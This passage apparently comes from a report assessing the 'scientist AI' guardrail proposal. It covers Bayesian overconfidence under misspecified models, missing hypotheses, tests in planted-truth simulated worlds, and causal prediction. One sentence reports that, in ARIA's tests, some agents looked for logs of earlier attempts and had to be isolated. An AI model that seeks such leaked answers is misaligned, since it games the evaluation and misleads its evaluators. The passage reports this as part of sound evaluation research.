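Yang and Zhu (2018) calculated in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that the posterior stays between 1% and 99% in 27% of datasets with 1,000 tosses, 9% with 10,000 and 0.9% with a million.

More data also makes the forecasts worse. Before the first toss, the average of the two models gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is correct. After 10,000 tosses, the forecast is usually close to 0.4 or 0.6. Comparing 5,050 heads with the 6,000 that the 0.6 model predicts would show that this model is wrong, but the posterior only compares the candidates with each other.

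The posterior can also be overconfident for a while when one candidate is closer to the truth. If the candidates are 0.42 and 0.6, the posterior will eventually favour the 0.42 model. But Yang and Zhu found that the 0.6 model gets more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of datasets with 1,000 tosses. The chance of such a confident mistake stays above 1% from 36 tosses to 11,611. This happens only when the candidates err in opposite directions. If they are 0.4 and 0.42, the posterior favours 0.42, as it should.

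### Near-certainty about evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian analyses that use DNA to infer how species are related often give evolutionary trees posterior probabilities near 100%. The first such analysis gave 0.9999 to a tree of five great apes, based on only 739 DNA positions. That tree was plausible, but analyses of a single dataset under different assumptions about evolution sometimes give conflicting trees probabilities near 100%.

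To see how such overconfidence could arise, researchers simulated DNA from four species in which some positions changed faster than others, and analysed it with a model that assumed all positions changed at the same rate. In one test, the four species all split from a common point, so the three trees that paired them up were equally wrong. With long sequences, one of the three trees usually got nearly all the probability, and which one depended on chance.

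In another test, one of the three trees was true, but the branch that distinguished it from the other two was very short. A wrong tree got more than 99% of the probability in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 DNA positions and in 16.6% of those with 10,000. With unlimited data, the true tree would get all the probability, but over this range, more data made a confident error more likely. Yang and Zhu think this may be a major cause of the suspicious probabilities in real studies. The simulations make that credible, but they can't show how many published trees are affected.

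### A regression that overlooks the best candidate

The posterior may also take a very long time to settle on the closest candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated a quantity that depended on four inputs, with candidate models that used between 0 and 50. All the models assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, but half the data points had no noise and were exactly zero, while the rest were noisier than average.

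The best candidate used only the four inputs that mattered, and had the right formula and average noise. But the posterior favoured models with many more inputs, which predicted poorly and with too much confidence. The posterior recovered only with very large samples, and needed even more data when the models could use up to 100 inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with no limit on the number of inputs, but they didn't prove this. When the noise really was equal everywhere, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well, and the extra inputs did no harm.

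The posterior's average over many models had a better log score than the best single candidate but a much worse squared error, so an evaluator who looked only at the log score would have missed the failure. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause problems, and it is unclear how often real data behave this way.

### Tempering, bagging and stacking

Statisticians have proposed several fixes. The table shows how three of them would apply to 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, when the correct forecast for the next toss is 0.5.

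| Repair | Weight on the 0.6 model | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 100% | 0.600 |
| Tempering, exponent 0.1 | 98% | 0.597 |
| Tempering, exponent 0.01 | 60% | 0.520 |
| Bagging, 10,000 tosses per sample | 84% | 0.568 |
| Bagging, 1,000 tosses per sample | 62% | 0.525 |
| Stacking | 52.5% | 0.505 |

Tempering raises each model's likelihood to a power below 1. An exponent of 0.1, for example, makes each record count a tenth as much. This suits models that treat each record as more informative than it is, such as the earlier one that assumed an instrument's errors were half their real size. With many readings, that model's 90% intervals contain the true value only 59% of the time, and more readings don't help. An exponent of 0.25 gives the intervals the correct width. But if the model also covers a second instrument and describes its errors correctly, the same exponent makes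 the intervals based on the second instrument twice as wide as they should be. Jewson notes that a single exponent generally can't correct the uncertainty about every quantity in a model.

Tempering with a fixed exponent only postpones the problem with the two coins, because the difference between heads and tails keeps growing. It also slows learning when one of the candidates is true. Grünwald and van Ommen choose the exponent from the data with a method called SafeBayes. It goes through the records in order and measures, for each exponent, how well a single model drawn at random from the tempered posterior would predict the next record. Scoring the average of the models instead tends to pick an exponent near 1, which does not fix the problem. In their regression, SafeBayes performed far better than ordinary inference when the models were wrong and only slightly worse when they were right.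 However, it had to update a separate posterior for each of 25 exponents after every record.

Bagging creates new datasets by drawing records at random from the original one, with replacement, and averages their posteriors. In the coin example, some of the new datasets contain more tails than heads, so the average is less extreme. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove that for two equally wrong models, each model's ordinary posterior probability goes to 0 or 1 as the data grow. If each new dataset is as large as the original, the bagged probability is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. With suitably smaller datasets, it goes to one half. When one of the models is true, bagging makes the probabilities slightly less extreme than they should be. Bagging usually requires computing about 100 posteriors, which is practical for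 a small statistical model, but for a scientist AI it could mean training about 100 Predictors.

Stacking, which Yao and colleagues adapted to Bayesian predictions in 2018, chooses the weights that make the combined forecast score best on records the models were not fitted to. It doesn't try to identify the true model. Here it gives the best forecast because the truth lies between the two candidates. If the candidates were 0.6 and 0.7, it could do no better than 0.6, and the same limit may apply to climate models with shared errors. The weights also aren't probabilities that the models are true, so a weight of 52.5% does not mean that the coin has a 52.5% chance of favouring heads. Stacking needs outcomes to score, so it can't choose weights for questions that never resolve.

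Newer methods replace the log score inside Bayes' rule with a measure less sensitive to surprising records. Jewson describes several that protect estimates from outliers, though they need extra calibration to give meaningful uncertainty. They would not help in the coin example, where the data contain no outliers. They could also be risky in a guardrail, since a few surprising records may be the only evidence of a rare hazard.

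For a scientist AI, a further drawback of these repairs is that they change the target. The theorems of Bengio and colleagues concern the ordinary posterior, P_n. Tempering also breaks the product rule of probability, because the probability forecast for two records together generally differs from the forecast for the first times the forecast for the second after updating on the first. A Predictor trained to match a tempered posterior could therefore fail a consistency check even with no computation error.

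### Hypotheses in unrestricted language and code

Adding the fair coin to the candidates would solve the problem without any of these repairs. With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, its log-odds against the 0.6 model would rise by about 184, enough to overcome a prior probability of one in a trillion. The scientist AI's design applies this idea broadly by allowing candidate models of any length in natural language, mathematics and code. Bengio and colleagues argue that one of these candidates should be correct. They rely on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a program can carry out any calculation that follows definite rules. Every known scientific model could then be written as a candidate.

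The argument supports Bengio and colleagues' requirement that a correct model be among the candidates, but doesn't prove it. They count a model as correct only if it reproduces P* exactly, including which records end up in the dataset, and known scientific models are mostly simplifications. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't imply that a program meeting this standard exists. They also require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. That is reasonable for physics, but a new technology or institution may meet this requirement only if the model describes it in terms of much more basic laws.

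A model may not need to match the true process exactly to forecast well. A model that gives a fair coin a 0.501 chance of heads has a divergence of only 0.000002. But if its only rival gave heads a 0.499 chance, a typical run of about 1.3 million tosses would give one of the two models a posterior probability of 99%. The system's forecasts would be excellent, but it would be almost certain that the fair coin was biased in a particular direction. A scientist AI would face this problem when users ask which explanation is true.

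If one of the candidate models is correct, the total log score that the exact posterior can lose to it is limited, however many records arrive. Suppose the prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its description, and the correct model takes 1,000 bits. Its prior probability is then 2 to the power −1,000, up to a constant, and the posterior's forecasts, made one record at a time, can lose at most about 693 points to it in total. Without a correct model there may be no such limit. The two-coin posterior, for example, loses about 0.020 points per toss indefinitely.

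But 693 points is a lot if the losses fall on dangerous questions. For the earlier hazard that causes harm half the time, suppose the correct model needs 1,000 more bits than a simpler rival that gives harm a probability of 0.01. Each relevant record favours the correct model by 1.6 points on average, so it needs about 430 of them to catch up, or 430 million records in total if one in a million is relevant. Until then, the exact posterior behaves almost as if the correct model were missing. The delay would be much shorter if general laws learned from common records already implied the hazard, because the correct model would then need few extra bits. The posterior may be able to predict an unprecedented hazard only through such laws.

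Bengio and colleagues recommend withholding answers when uncertainty is large, but this helps only if the system's probabilities reflect that uncertainty. In the two-coin example, the posterior puts almost all its probability on a wrong model, so a rule that withholds uncertain answers would not withhold the system's claims about the coin.

Limited search can cause the same overconfidence even when the exact posterior is sound. The Predictor can't consider every program, and the Explainer proposes only a small set of statements for each question. If training never leads the network to represent the fair coin, Q may behave like a posterior over just the 0.4 and 0.6 models. P_n would give most of its probability to the fair coin, so the mistake would count as computation error. A more expressive language therefore turns some model error into computation error, which more computing can in principle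 reduce if the search finds the missing hypothesis.

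## Whether the rival hypotheses were considered

A Predictor can be too confident in a wrong explanation because a better one is missing. Scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, is thought to come from a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. Suppose a similar protein causes a new disease, and someone asks a scientist AI for the cause. The Explainer may never propose a protein, even though it could describe one. Or it may propose one, but the Predictor may give it a probability of 1% when the exact posterior, P_n, gives it 30%. It may also be that nobody can express the right explanation yet. In 1900, no one studying scrapie could have proposed a misfolded protein, because biologists didn't know that proteins fold.

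### Listing every hypothesis

An evaluator can measure missing proposals and wrong weights directly if the problem is small enough to list every hypothesis. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) did this for causal graphs, whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs without loops. Deleu and colleagues generated 100 data points from a random graph, then applied Bayes' rule to every possible graph to get the exact posterior.

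They compared the exact posterior with samples from a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a neural network that builds a graph one arrow at a time. It is trained to produce each graph in proportion to that graph's posterior probability. Over 20 such experiments, the share of sampled graphs with a given arrow correlated strongly with the arrow's exact probability.

An evaluator who has the exact posterior can also tell a missing hypothesis from an underweighted one. A graph with a posterior probability of 2% should appear about 20 times in 1,000 samples. If it appears four times, the sampler underweights it. If it never appears, the sampler almost certainly proposes it far too rarely or can't propose it, since a correct sampler would miss it in only about two of every billion sets of 1,000 samples.

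Matching the probability of each arrow is a weaker test than matching the probabilities of whole graphs. Suppose the posterior probability is 50% for a graph with two particular arrows and 50% for a graph with neither. A sampler that includes each arrow independently half the time matches both arrow probabilities, but half of its graphs have exactly one arrow, which has zero probability under the posterior.

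*GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) therefore compared whole distributions. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the exact posterior (lower is better).

| Training objective | Graphs used in training | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | Exploratory | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| GFlowNet | Sampler's own | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL | Sampler's own | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
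| Reverse KL | Exploratory | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

A sampler that trains only on its own graphs gets no correction on graphs it never produces. Exploration solved this for the GFlowNet objective but didn't help the reverse KL objective on the larger graphs, probably because that objective requires reweighting exploratory samples, which adds a lot of noise.

A sampler can have a low training loss and still miss hypotheses. If it omits an explanation with posterior probability m but gets the relative weights of all the others right, its reverse KL divergence from the posterior is −ln(1 − m). That is about 0.105 for a 10% explanation and 0.010 for a 1% explanation. A developer might ignore a divergence of 0.010, but in a guardrail the omitted explanation could be the only one that predicts serious harm.

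Even ten variables allow about 4 quintillion graphs, too many to list. An evaluator can still compare searches, because the full list isn't needed to tell which of two graphs is more probable. On measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, the best group of equivalent graphs that Deleu and colleagues' sampler found scored higher than the best from one established sampler but lower than the best from another, so their sampler had missed at least one better explanation.

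*HypoSpace* (2025) tested language models on three tasks in which many hypotheses fit the same observations and all of the valid ones were listed. Even frontier reasoning models, whose proposals were mostly valid, repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the valid hypotheses as their number grew. Checking only whether each proposal fit the data would not have revealed this.

### Planting the truth in a simulated world

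In larger problems, an evaluator can build a world with a known law and test whether a system discovers that law. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes 22 such worlds, with features like hidden particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. A language model had up to 16 rounds to place test particles and see noisy measurements of their motion. It then submitted a written explanation and a program that predicted motion. Another language model graded the explanation against a rubric written by people. Passing a world required a prediction error below 10% of the natural variation and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

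| Result | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average explanation score | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Typical prediction error, relative to variation | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Worlds passed in one attempt | 26.4% | 21.7% |
| Worlds passed within five attempts | 50.0% | 36.4% |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of the 11 models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best explanation score, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is small enough to be chance. The effect of extra experiments is more informative. After four rounds, GPT-5.5's prediction error kept falling but its explanations stopped improving significantly, while Claude Opus 4.7's explanations improved up to 16 rounds. A falling prediction error can therefore mean that a system is refining the wrong law.

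The models sometimes failed to propose the right hypothesis and sometimes gave hypotheses the wrong weight. In a world with ten hidden sources of gravity, neither model proposed hidden sources. To fit the data, Claude Opus 4.7 assumed that the visible particles pulled harder, and GPT-5.5 invented other forces. In a world with three kinds of particle, two Claude runs worked out from the data that the particles differed, then rejected the idea as overfitting.

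Wiemann and colleagues also classified why 50 runs on 11 of the worlds failed the prediction test. In 9 of GPT-5.5's 20 failures and 6 of Claude's 30, the main problem was that the model never considered the right kind of law. Another 8 of Claude's failures, but only 1 of GPT-5.5's, came mainly from experiments that couldn't separate the competing hypotheses. These counts are rough, because Claude Opus 4.7 did the classifying and had to choose one cause per run.

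The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) ran a similar test in five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026, *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*). The system, Albert, uses one agent to propose hypotheses and another to choose which to test, so readers can often tell from its logs whether a missed rule was never proposed or was proposed but never tested. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In physics, ecology and genetics, neither found more than three, and some of the rules were not found by any model.

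ARIA's scoring is generous because it takes the best of three runs and doesn't penalise false rules. A system that finds three real rules and invents two gets the same score as one that proposes only the three real rules. A test of a scientist AI should also require a probability for each proposed rule and score those probabilities. Rowstron and Chadha also had to isolate their runs, because some agents looked for the logs of earlier attempts.

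More recent models still have trouble with such tests. *Unsatz* (2026) reports that the best of nine language models solved 48 of 80 generated worlds. Even agents that correctly identified which parts of a system interacted often wrote inadequate equations for them.

Since people have to write the planted laws, these tests can't include a law that nobody can express. But an evaluator can imitate the problem by restricting the system's language. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) had a simple program learn the words of an invented language, including two whose meanings the program couldn't represent. One of them applied only when a scene had more objects than the previous scene. The program left both words untranslated in all 30 runs instead of settling on wrong meanings. Wrong meanings are easier to reject when words follow exact rules, because one clear counterexample can rule a meaning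 out. When the candidates give only probabilities, as in the two-coin example, a single observation rarely can.

### Estimating what a sampler has not yet produced

When nobody can list the hypotheses, an evaluator can still estimate the probability that a sampler's next output will be one it hasn't produced before. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the share of the sample that appears exactly once (*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a formal definition). For example, if the Explainer gives 1,000 independent explanations of the sheep disease and 80 of them appear exactly once, the next explanation has about an 8% chance of being new.

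To see why this works, take an explanation that the sampler produces with probability p. In n samples, it appears exactly once with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all explanations and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate:

Σ p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

The expected unseen probability is Σ p × (1 − p)^n, since an explanation stays unseen with probability (1 − p)^n. The terms of the two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for the rare explanations that are likely to be missed. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For 1,000 samples, the bias is below 0.001, and chance adds an error of roughly one percentage point.

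The evaluator also has to decide when two explanations are the same. If every rewording counts as new, nearly every sampled explanation will appear only once and the estimate will be close to 100%. If "a virus" and "a virus spread by ticks" count as the same, the estimate may be far too low.

The estimate doesn't cover explanations the sampler can't produce. If the Explainer never proposes proteins, their p is zero, so they add nothing to either sum. A sampler that always answers "a virus" gets an estimate of 0%, even if the cause is a protein. The 8% is also a share of the sampler's probability, not P_n's. The sampler might give proteins a probability of 0.001% when P_n gives them 30%. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a refined version of the estimate to measure how much knowledge a language model has not yet expressed, but this too covers only what the model could produce.

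Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, add that the unseen outputs may be worthless, since most of the 8% could lie on explanations that don't fit the data. They also model how a rival can disappear when developers repeatedly retrain a sampler on its own outputs that a checker has accepted. If each round adds 0.5 to the log-odds of an accepted explanation against an undiscovered rival, 20 rounds multiply those odds by about 22,000. The Good–Turing estimate could fall as the sampler repeats itself more, and an evaluator might mistake this for a more complete search.

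Pulling each update back towards a fixed original distribution limits this effect. If this pull were a quarter as strong as the conservative pull towards the current sampler, the total multiplication in the example would never exceed about 7. But the pull can't add an explanation that the sampler couldn't produce from the start.

Explanations from other systems or from people can reveal such gaps. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that hypotheses from reasoning models were more varied than those from non-reasoning models, which were very similar to one another. Pooling hypotheses from several reasoning models is therefore probably more useful than pooling those from several non-reasoning models, though varied hypotheses can still all be wrong.

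### Predictive checks

An evaluator can use a posterior predictive check to look for signs that every current hypothesis is wrong. The evaluator draws a hypothesis from the posterior, uses it to simulate a dataset as large as the real one, and repeats this many times. If some feature of the real data almost never appears in the simulations, the current hypotheses are probably missing something.

In the two-coin example, about 95% of datasets simulated from the posterior would have between 5,900 and 6,100 heads. The real dataset had 5,050, so the check would fail clearly. The failure would give the evaluator a reason to look for a missing hypothesis, but it wouldn't show that the missing hypothesis was the fair coin.

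The result depends on which feature the evaluator compares. Simulations from Dawid's rain forecaster, which treated days as independent, would have about the right number of wet days. But over 1,000 days, they would switch between wet and dry about 500 times, while the real weather would switch only about 200 times. Comparing the number of switches would therefore reveal the missing dependence between days. Testing on data that the model hasn't used also helps, because the model can't have adjusted to it.

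The warning is also useful only if someone acts on it. In the world with three kinds of particle, GPT-5.5 didn't try another kind of law even though its fitting error stayed about equally high through four consecutive attempts. *Unsatz* found that agents accepted changes that merely reduced the error on data they had already used.

### When every rival fits the data

Predictive checks can't detect a missing hypothesis if the existing ones explain all the data. Suppose every test of a new compound used a dose below 10 milligrams and caused no harm. Under one hypothesis, a 20-milligram dose has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. Under a rival hypothesis, the compound becomes toxic above 10 milligrams, so the chance is 50%. Both predict no harm at doses below 10 milligrams, so more tests at those doses wouldn't change their relative probabilities.

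If the rival has a prior probability of 10%, the posterior probability of harm at 20 milligrams is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5.1%. If the Explainer never proposes the rival, the Predictor's answer may be close to 0.1%. Both versions pass every predictive check on the existing data, but a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the dose in the first case and allow it in the second.

More experiments help only if they test the right conditions. A common strategy is to measure where the current hypotheses disagree most. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on finding an equation with a narrow peak in an unmeasured range. Simple models fitted to the surrounding data make similar predictions in that range, so the strategy directs measurements elsewhere and can miss the peak. Some experiments should therefore test unmeasured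 conditions even when the current hypotheses agree. For the compound, this could mean testing higher doses on cells in a laboratory.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that this problem affects science as a whole. Scientists often support a fundamental theory by ruling out its rivals. This works only if they have considered the true theory, and in the past they often hadn't. Eighteenth-century physicists, for example, hadn't conceived of general relativity, though it fit their evidence about as well as Newton's theory did. Stanford infers from many such cases that today's fundamental theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

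One reply is that modern science has far more researchers and better methods, so past failures are a poor guide. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may discourage radical ideas. Another reply is that the successful parts of old theories tend to survive. Newton's equations still accurately predict the motion of most everyday objects, even though general relativity explains gravity very differently.

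The survival of successful predictions seems the more important reply for a guardrail, which needs accurate estimates of harm but not necessarily the final theory. This reply is much less reassuring outside the conditions that people have tested, such as at doses above 10 milligrams. An AI system might also search many more alternatives than scientists can, which would weaken the comparison with history, but the planted-truth tests so far give little reason to assume that it would find the right one.

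### The probability of "none of the above"

An obvious response is to reserve some probability for explanations that nobody has proposed. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) discussed this while averaging over theories of consciousness to judge whether AI systems are conscious. It raised the problems of what probability to give an unknown theory and what such a theory would predict.

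Suppose "none of the above" starts at 5%, and the known theories together give a new observation a probability of 0.01. Applying Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the observation under "none of the above", but there is no theory from which to calculate it. If someone chooses 0.001, the 5% falls to about 0.5%. If they choose 0.01, it stays at 5%, and if they choose 0.1, it rises to about 34%.

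Planted-truth tests could suggest a starting value. In Wiemann and colleagues' analysis, 15 of 110 runs (about 14%) failed mainly because the model never considered the right kind of law. But the designers deliberately chose unusual laws, so the rate could be very different for questions about toxicology.

Even with a reasonable starting value, a guardrail would need an estimate of how likely harm is if none of the known explanations is right. If the operator reserves 5% for that case and assumes a 50% chance of harm in it, every action gets a risk of at least 2.5%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks every action. If the operator assumes the same risk as under the known explanations, reserving the 5% doesn't change the estimated risk. The operator could reserve more probability for unfamiliar subjects than for familiar ones, but would still have to set the chance of harm by judgement.

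## Checking causal and counterfactual predictions

A guardrail has to predict what an action would cause, and a Predictor can have an excellent record on ordinary forecasts without being able to do that. Suppose half of all headaches are mild and half are severe. Within an hour, 80% of the mild ones and 20% of the severe ones go away, whatever people take. People take a useless pill for 80% of severe headaches but only 20% of mild ones. Headaches then go away 32% of the time when people take the pill and 68% of the time when they don't. If a trial assigned the pill at random, 50% of headaches would go away in both groups.

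If we learn that someone took the pill, we should give relief a probability of 32%, because people who take it usually have a severe headache. We should use 50% instead when deciding whether to give the pill to someone picked at random. A Predictor that gave 32% in both cases would be perfectly calibrated on records of what people chose to do, but it would make a useless pill look harmful.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

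Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022), building on Judea Pearl's work, sort such questions into three levels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the upper two with aspirin. A second-level question is whether taking aspirin will cure a headache, and a third-level question is whether the aspirin stopped a headache. In the notation, do(x) means that someone sets x instead of just observing it, and y_x is the outcome that x would have led to.

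| Question | Notation | Example | Evidence that can test the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will be seen? | P(y given x) | Will someone who took the pill feel better? | Records of what happened |
| What would follow an action? | P(y given do(x)) | If I give someone the pill, will they feel better? | Experiments that assign the action at random |
| What would have happened otherwise? | P(y_x given x′ and y′) | Someone took the pill and felt better. Would they have felt better without it? | Usually none that settles it, though experiments can narrow the range |

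*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that answers at a higher level determine those at the levels below, but generally not the reverse. *Pearl Causal Hierarchy on Image Data* (2022) concludes from a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that predicting the effect of an action requires some knowledge of causes beyond the observational data. A researcher who knew that severity was the only relevant difference between people who took the pill and people who didn't could compare people with equally severe headaches and find no effect, but the records alone can't show that severity was the only relevant difference.

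### One trial result, two opposite drugs

Suppose a trial gives a drug to 1,000 patients at random and nothing to 1,000 others, and 500 recover in each group. The drug may do nothing, or it may reverse every patient's outcome, curing those who would have stayed ill without it and preventing the others from recovering.

| Type of patient | If the drug does nothing | If the drug reverses outcomes |
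|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drug | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 50% |
| Stays ill with or without the drug | 50% | 0% |

If half of the patients in a trial recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug might do nothing, or it might reverse every patient's outcome. A patient who took the drug and recovered would certainly have recovered without it in the first case, and would certainly have stayed ill in the second. Even a trial of a million people couldn't distinguish the two cases, because each patient shows only one of the two outcomes. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes this as the difference between marginal and joint outcomes. The trial measures how often people recover under each treatment, while the counterfactual depends on how the two outcomes are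 related in the same person.

The scientist AI's candidate models do give answers to such questions. Each model computes an outcome from its causes and some random noise, here a fair coin η that is 1 or 0. If the drug does nothing, a patient recovers whenever η is 1. If the drug reverses outcomes, an untreated patient recovers when η is 1 and a treated patient recovers when η is 0. To find out what would have happened under a different treatment, one works out η from the actual treatment and outcome, then changes the treatment and recomputes the outcome with the same η.

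The trial's results are equally probable under both models, so updating on them by Bayes' rule does not change the models' relative probabilities. If these are the only candidate models and the prior favours the one in which the drug is useless by nine to one, the target posterior P_n gives a 90% chance that the patient would have recovered anyway, the same as before the trial. An evaluator could check whether Q also gives 90%, but could not use a trial of this kind to show that 90% is a good answer.

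More lopsided results narrow the range of possible counterfactual answers. If 90% of patients recover with a drug and 10% without it, at most 10% can be people who recover either way. So among those who took the drug and recovered, at most one in nine would have recovered without it. Extra measurements can also narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides the patients in the 50–50 trial into two groups. If every treated patient and no untreated patient recovers in one group, and the opposite happens in the other, the drug must be changing every patient's outcome. Giving the same patient the drug one month and nothing the next shows what would have happened otherwise only if the patient would respond the same way both times. To check counterfactual answers directly, evaluators probably have to use simulated worlds, where they can rerun the same random numbers with a different action.

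### Predictions compared with experiments

Predictions about actions are easier to test, because someone can run the experiment. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde demonstrated such a test using a US job-training programme that had assigned applicants at random. Comparing participants with the control group gave a trustworthy estimate of the programme's effect on earnings. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from national surveys and applied the usual statistical corrections, as economists do when they have no experiment. These estimates varied widely and often failed to match the experimental one. An evaluator could test a Predictor the same way, by supplying only the observational data and comparing its answer with an experimental result it had no access to.

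Biologists run many such experiments by silencing or activating genes in cells and measuring how other genes respond. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models, five of them foundation models, with deliberately simple methods. None of the seven predicted the effects of changing one or two genes better than the simple methods did.

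The simple methods in such comparisons can be very crude. For every new gene, one method in *Systema* predicts the average of all the altered cells in the data. Another, for pairs of genes, averages the responses to each gene alone. Across ten datasets, these two methods performed about as well as three established models. An average can do well if most changes provoke a similar general reaction in the cell, so a good score may show little about how well a model predicts the effects specific to a particular gene.

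*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that researchers have used foundation models to predict the effects of silencing a gene by setting its activity to zero in the input and seeing what the model predicts for the other genes. But a model that has learned mainly from undisturbed cells may be predicting what cells look like when the gene happens to be inactive, which can differ from what happens when someone silences it.

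The review considers the question open because some newer benchmarks use measures on which foundation models do better. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* examines a related task, predicting how an unseen group of cells responds to a single stimulus. It reports that a calibration method without a neural network performed as well as or better than deep learning models on four datasets.

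Language models did better on social science. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate how samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. It estimated each effect by comparing the answers of simulated participants who were shown different material. These estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as that of human forecasts. The version published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, found that the correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public by the model's training cutoff, so memorization can't explain all of the model's accuracy.

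But the estimated effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, which adds that human forecasters also overestimated the effects. Such errors of scale don't affect the correlation, but they can matter for decisions. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, someone who wants the best message will choose correctly, but someone who funds only messages that shift opinion by at least 4 points will wrongly fund two. In a second archive of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

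Natural-science experiments are a harder test. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about results in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Fifteen language models without web access had to predict each result from a description of the experiment. The models got 14–26% right, and experts in the relevant subfields got about 20%. Because 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, guessing on those and getting all the others wrong would have scored about 10–13% overall.

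The experts' feasibility ratings were a much better guide to their accuracy than the models' ratings were. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% at the lowest rating to about 80% at the highest. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever rating they gave. But the models were more accurate on results that the experts rated as more feasible to predict, so a laboratory could use human judgement to decide which of a model's predictions deserve attention.

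Background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while facts the models supplied themselves usually lowered it. The scientist AI could have the same problem, because its Explainer also has to propose what is relevant, though the Explainer would be trained differently. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so current models may do better.

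### Accurate sequences without the mechanism

Evaluators can't test every action a user might ask about, so they want to know whether a model has learned the mechanism that determines the results. Predicting sequences accurately is weak evidence that it has. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained language models on taxi routes, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. If two routes end at the same intersection, a model that has learned the street map should allow the same onward journeys after both. A model trained on random routes scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn, but 50% when the test also covered longer journeys.

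They also tested models of the board game Othello by replacing some of a model's moves with other legal ones. These replacements are like interventions because they put the model in positions that expert players rarely reach. A model trained on computer-generated games still played legal games almost every time, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. This difference suggests that the variety of training games can matter more than the quality of play.

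*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), also by Vafa and colleagues, tested a model that predicted planets' paths very accurately. They gave it a small amount of data on a new task, predicting the forces on the planets, and examined how it extrapolated. The force law that best fitted its predictions was nonsensical. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out that Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet goes next, but Newton's laws explain why it goes there, which matters when someone intervenes. If a planet in a circular orbit suddenly moved 50% faster, it would escape its star, but an ellipse fitted to its past positions would still predict the old orbit.

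These are small models with narrow training data, so a large general model might not fail in the same way. Evaluators can still test one by changing the situation to one that its training data rarely contains, or by asking for a quantity that only the mechanism determines. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on their extrapolation test also did better when trained on new tasks that depended on the same mechanism.

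### Outcomes that blocking hides

An overcautious guardrail can have a good track record because nobody sees what the blocked actions would have done. In the earlier example, the Predictor gave each of the 1,000 blocked actions a risk of 0.30. If their real risk was 0.03, the record of the 9,000 allowed actions would be the same.

Where mistakes are minor and reversible, the operator can let a random 5% of the blocked actions go ahead, or about 50 of the 1,000. If the Predictor is right, about 15 of them will cause harm, but if the real risk is 0.03, only one or two will. With the earlier losses of 20 for each harm and 1 for each blocked action, the experiment adds 250 to the expected loss if the Predictor is right, which is about 5% of the total.

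Staff have to randomly choose which blocked actions to release. If they release the ones that look safe to them, a low rate of harm among those is little evidence about the rest. Even random release measures only the average risk of the blocked actions. It can't show what any particular action that stayed blocked would have done, just as a drug trial can't show what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment.

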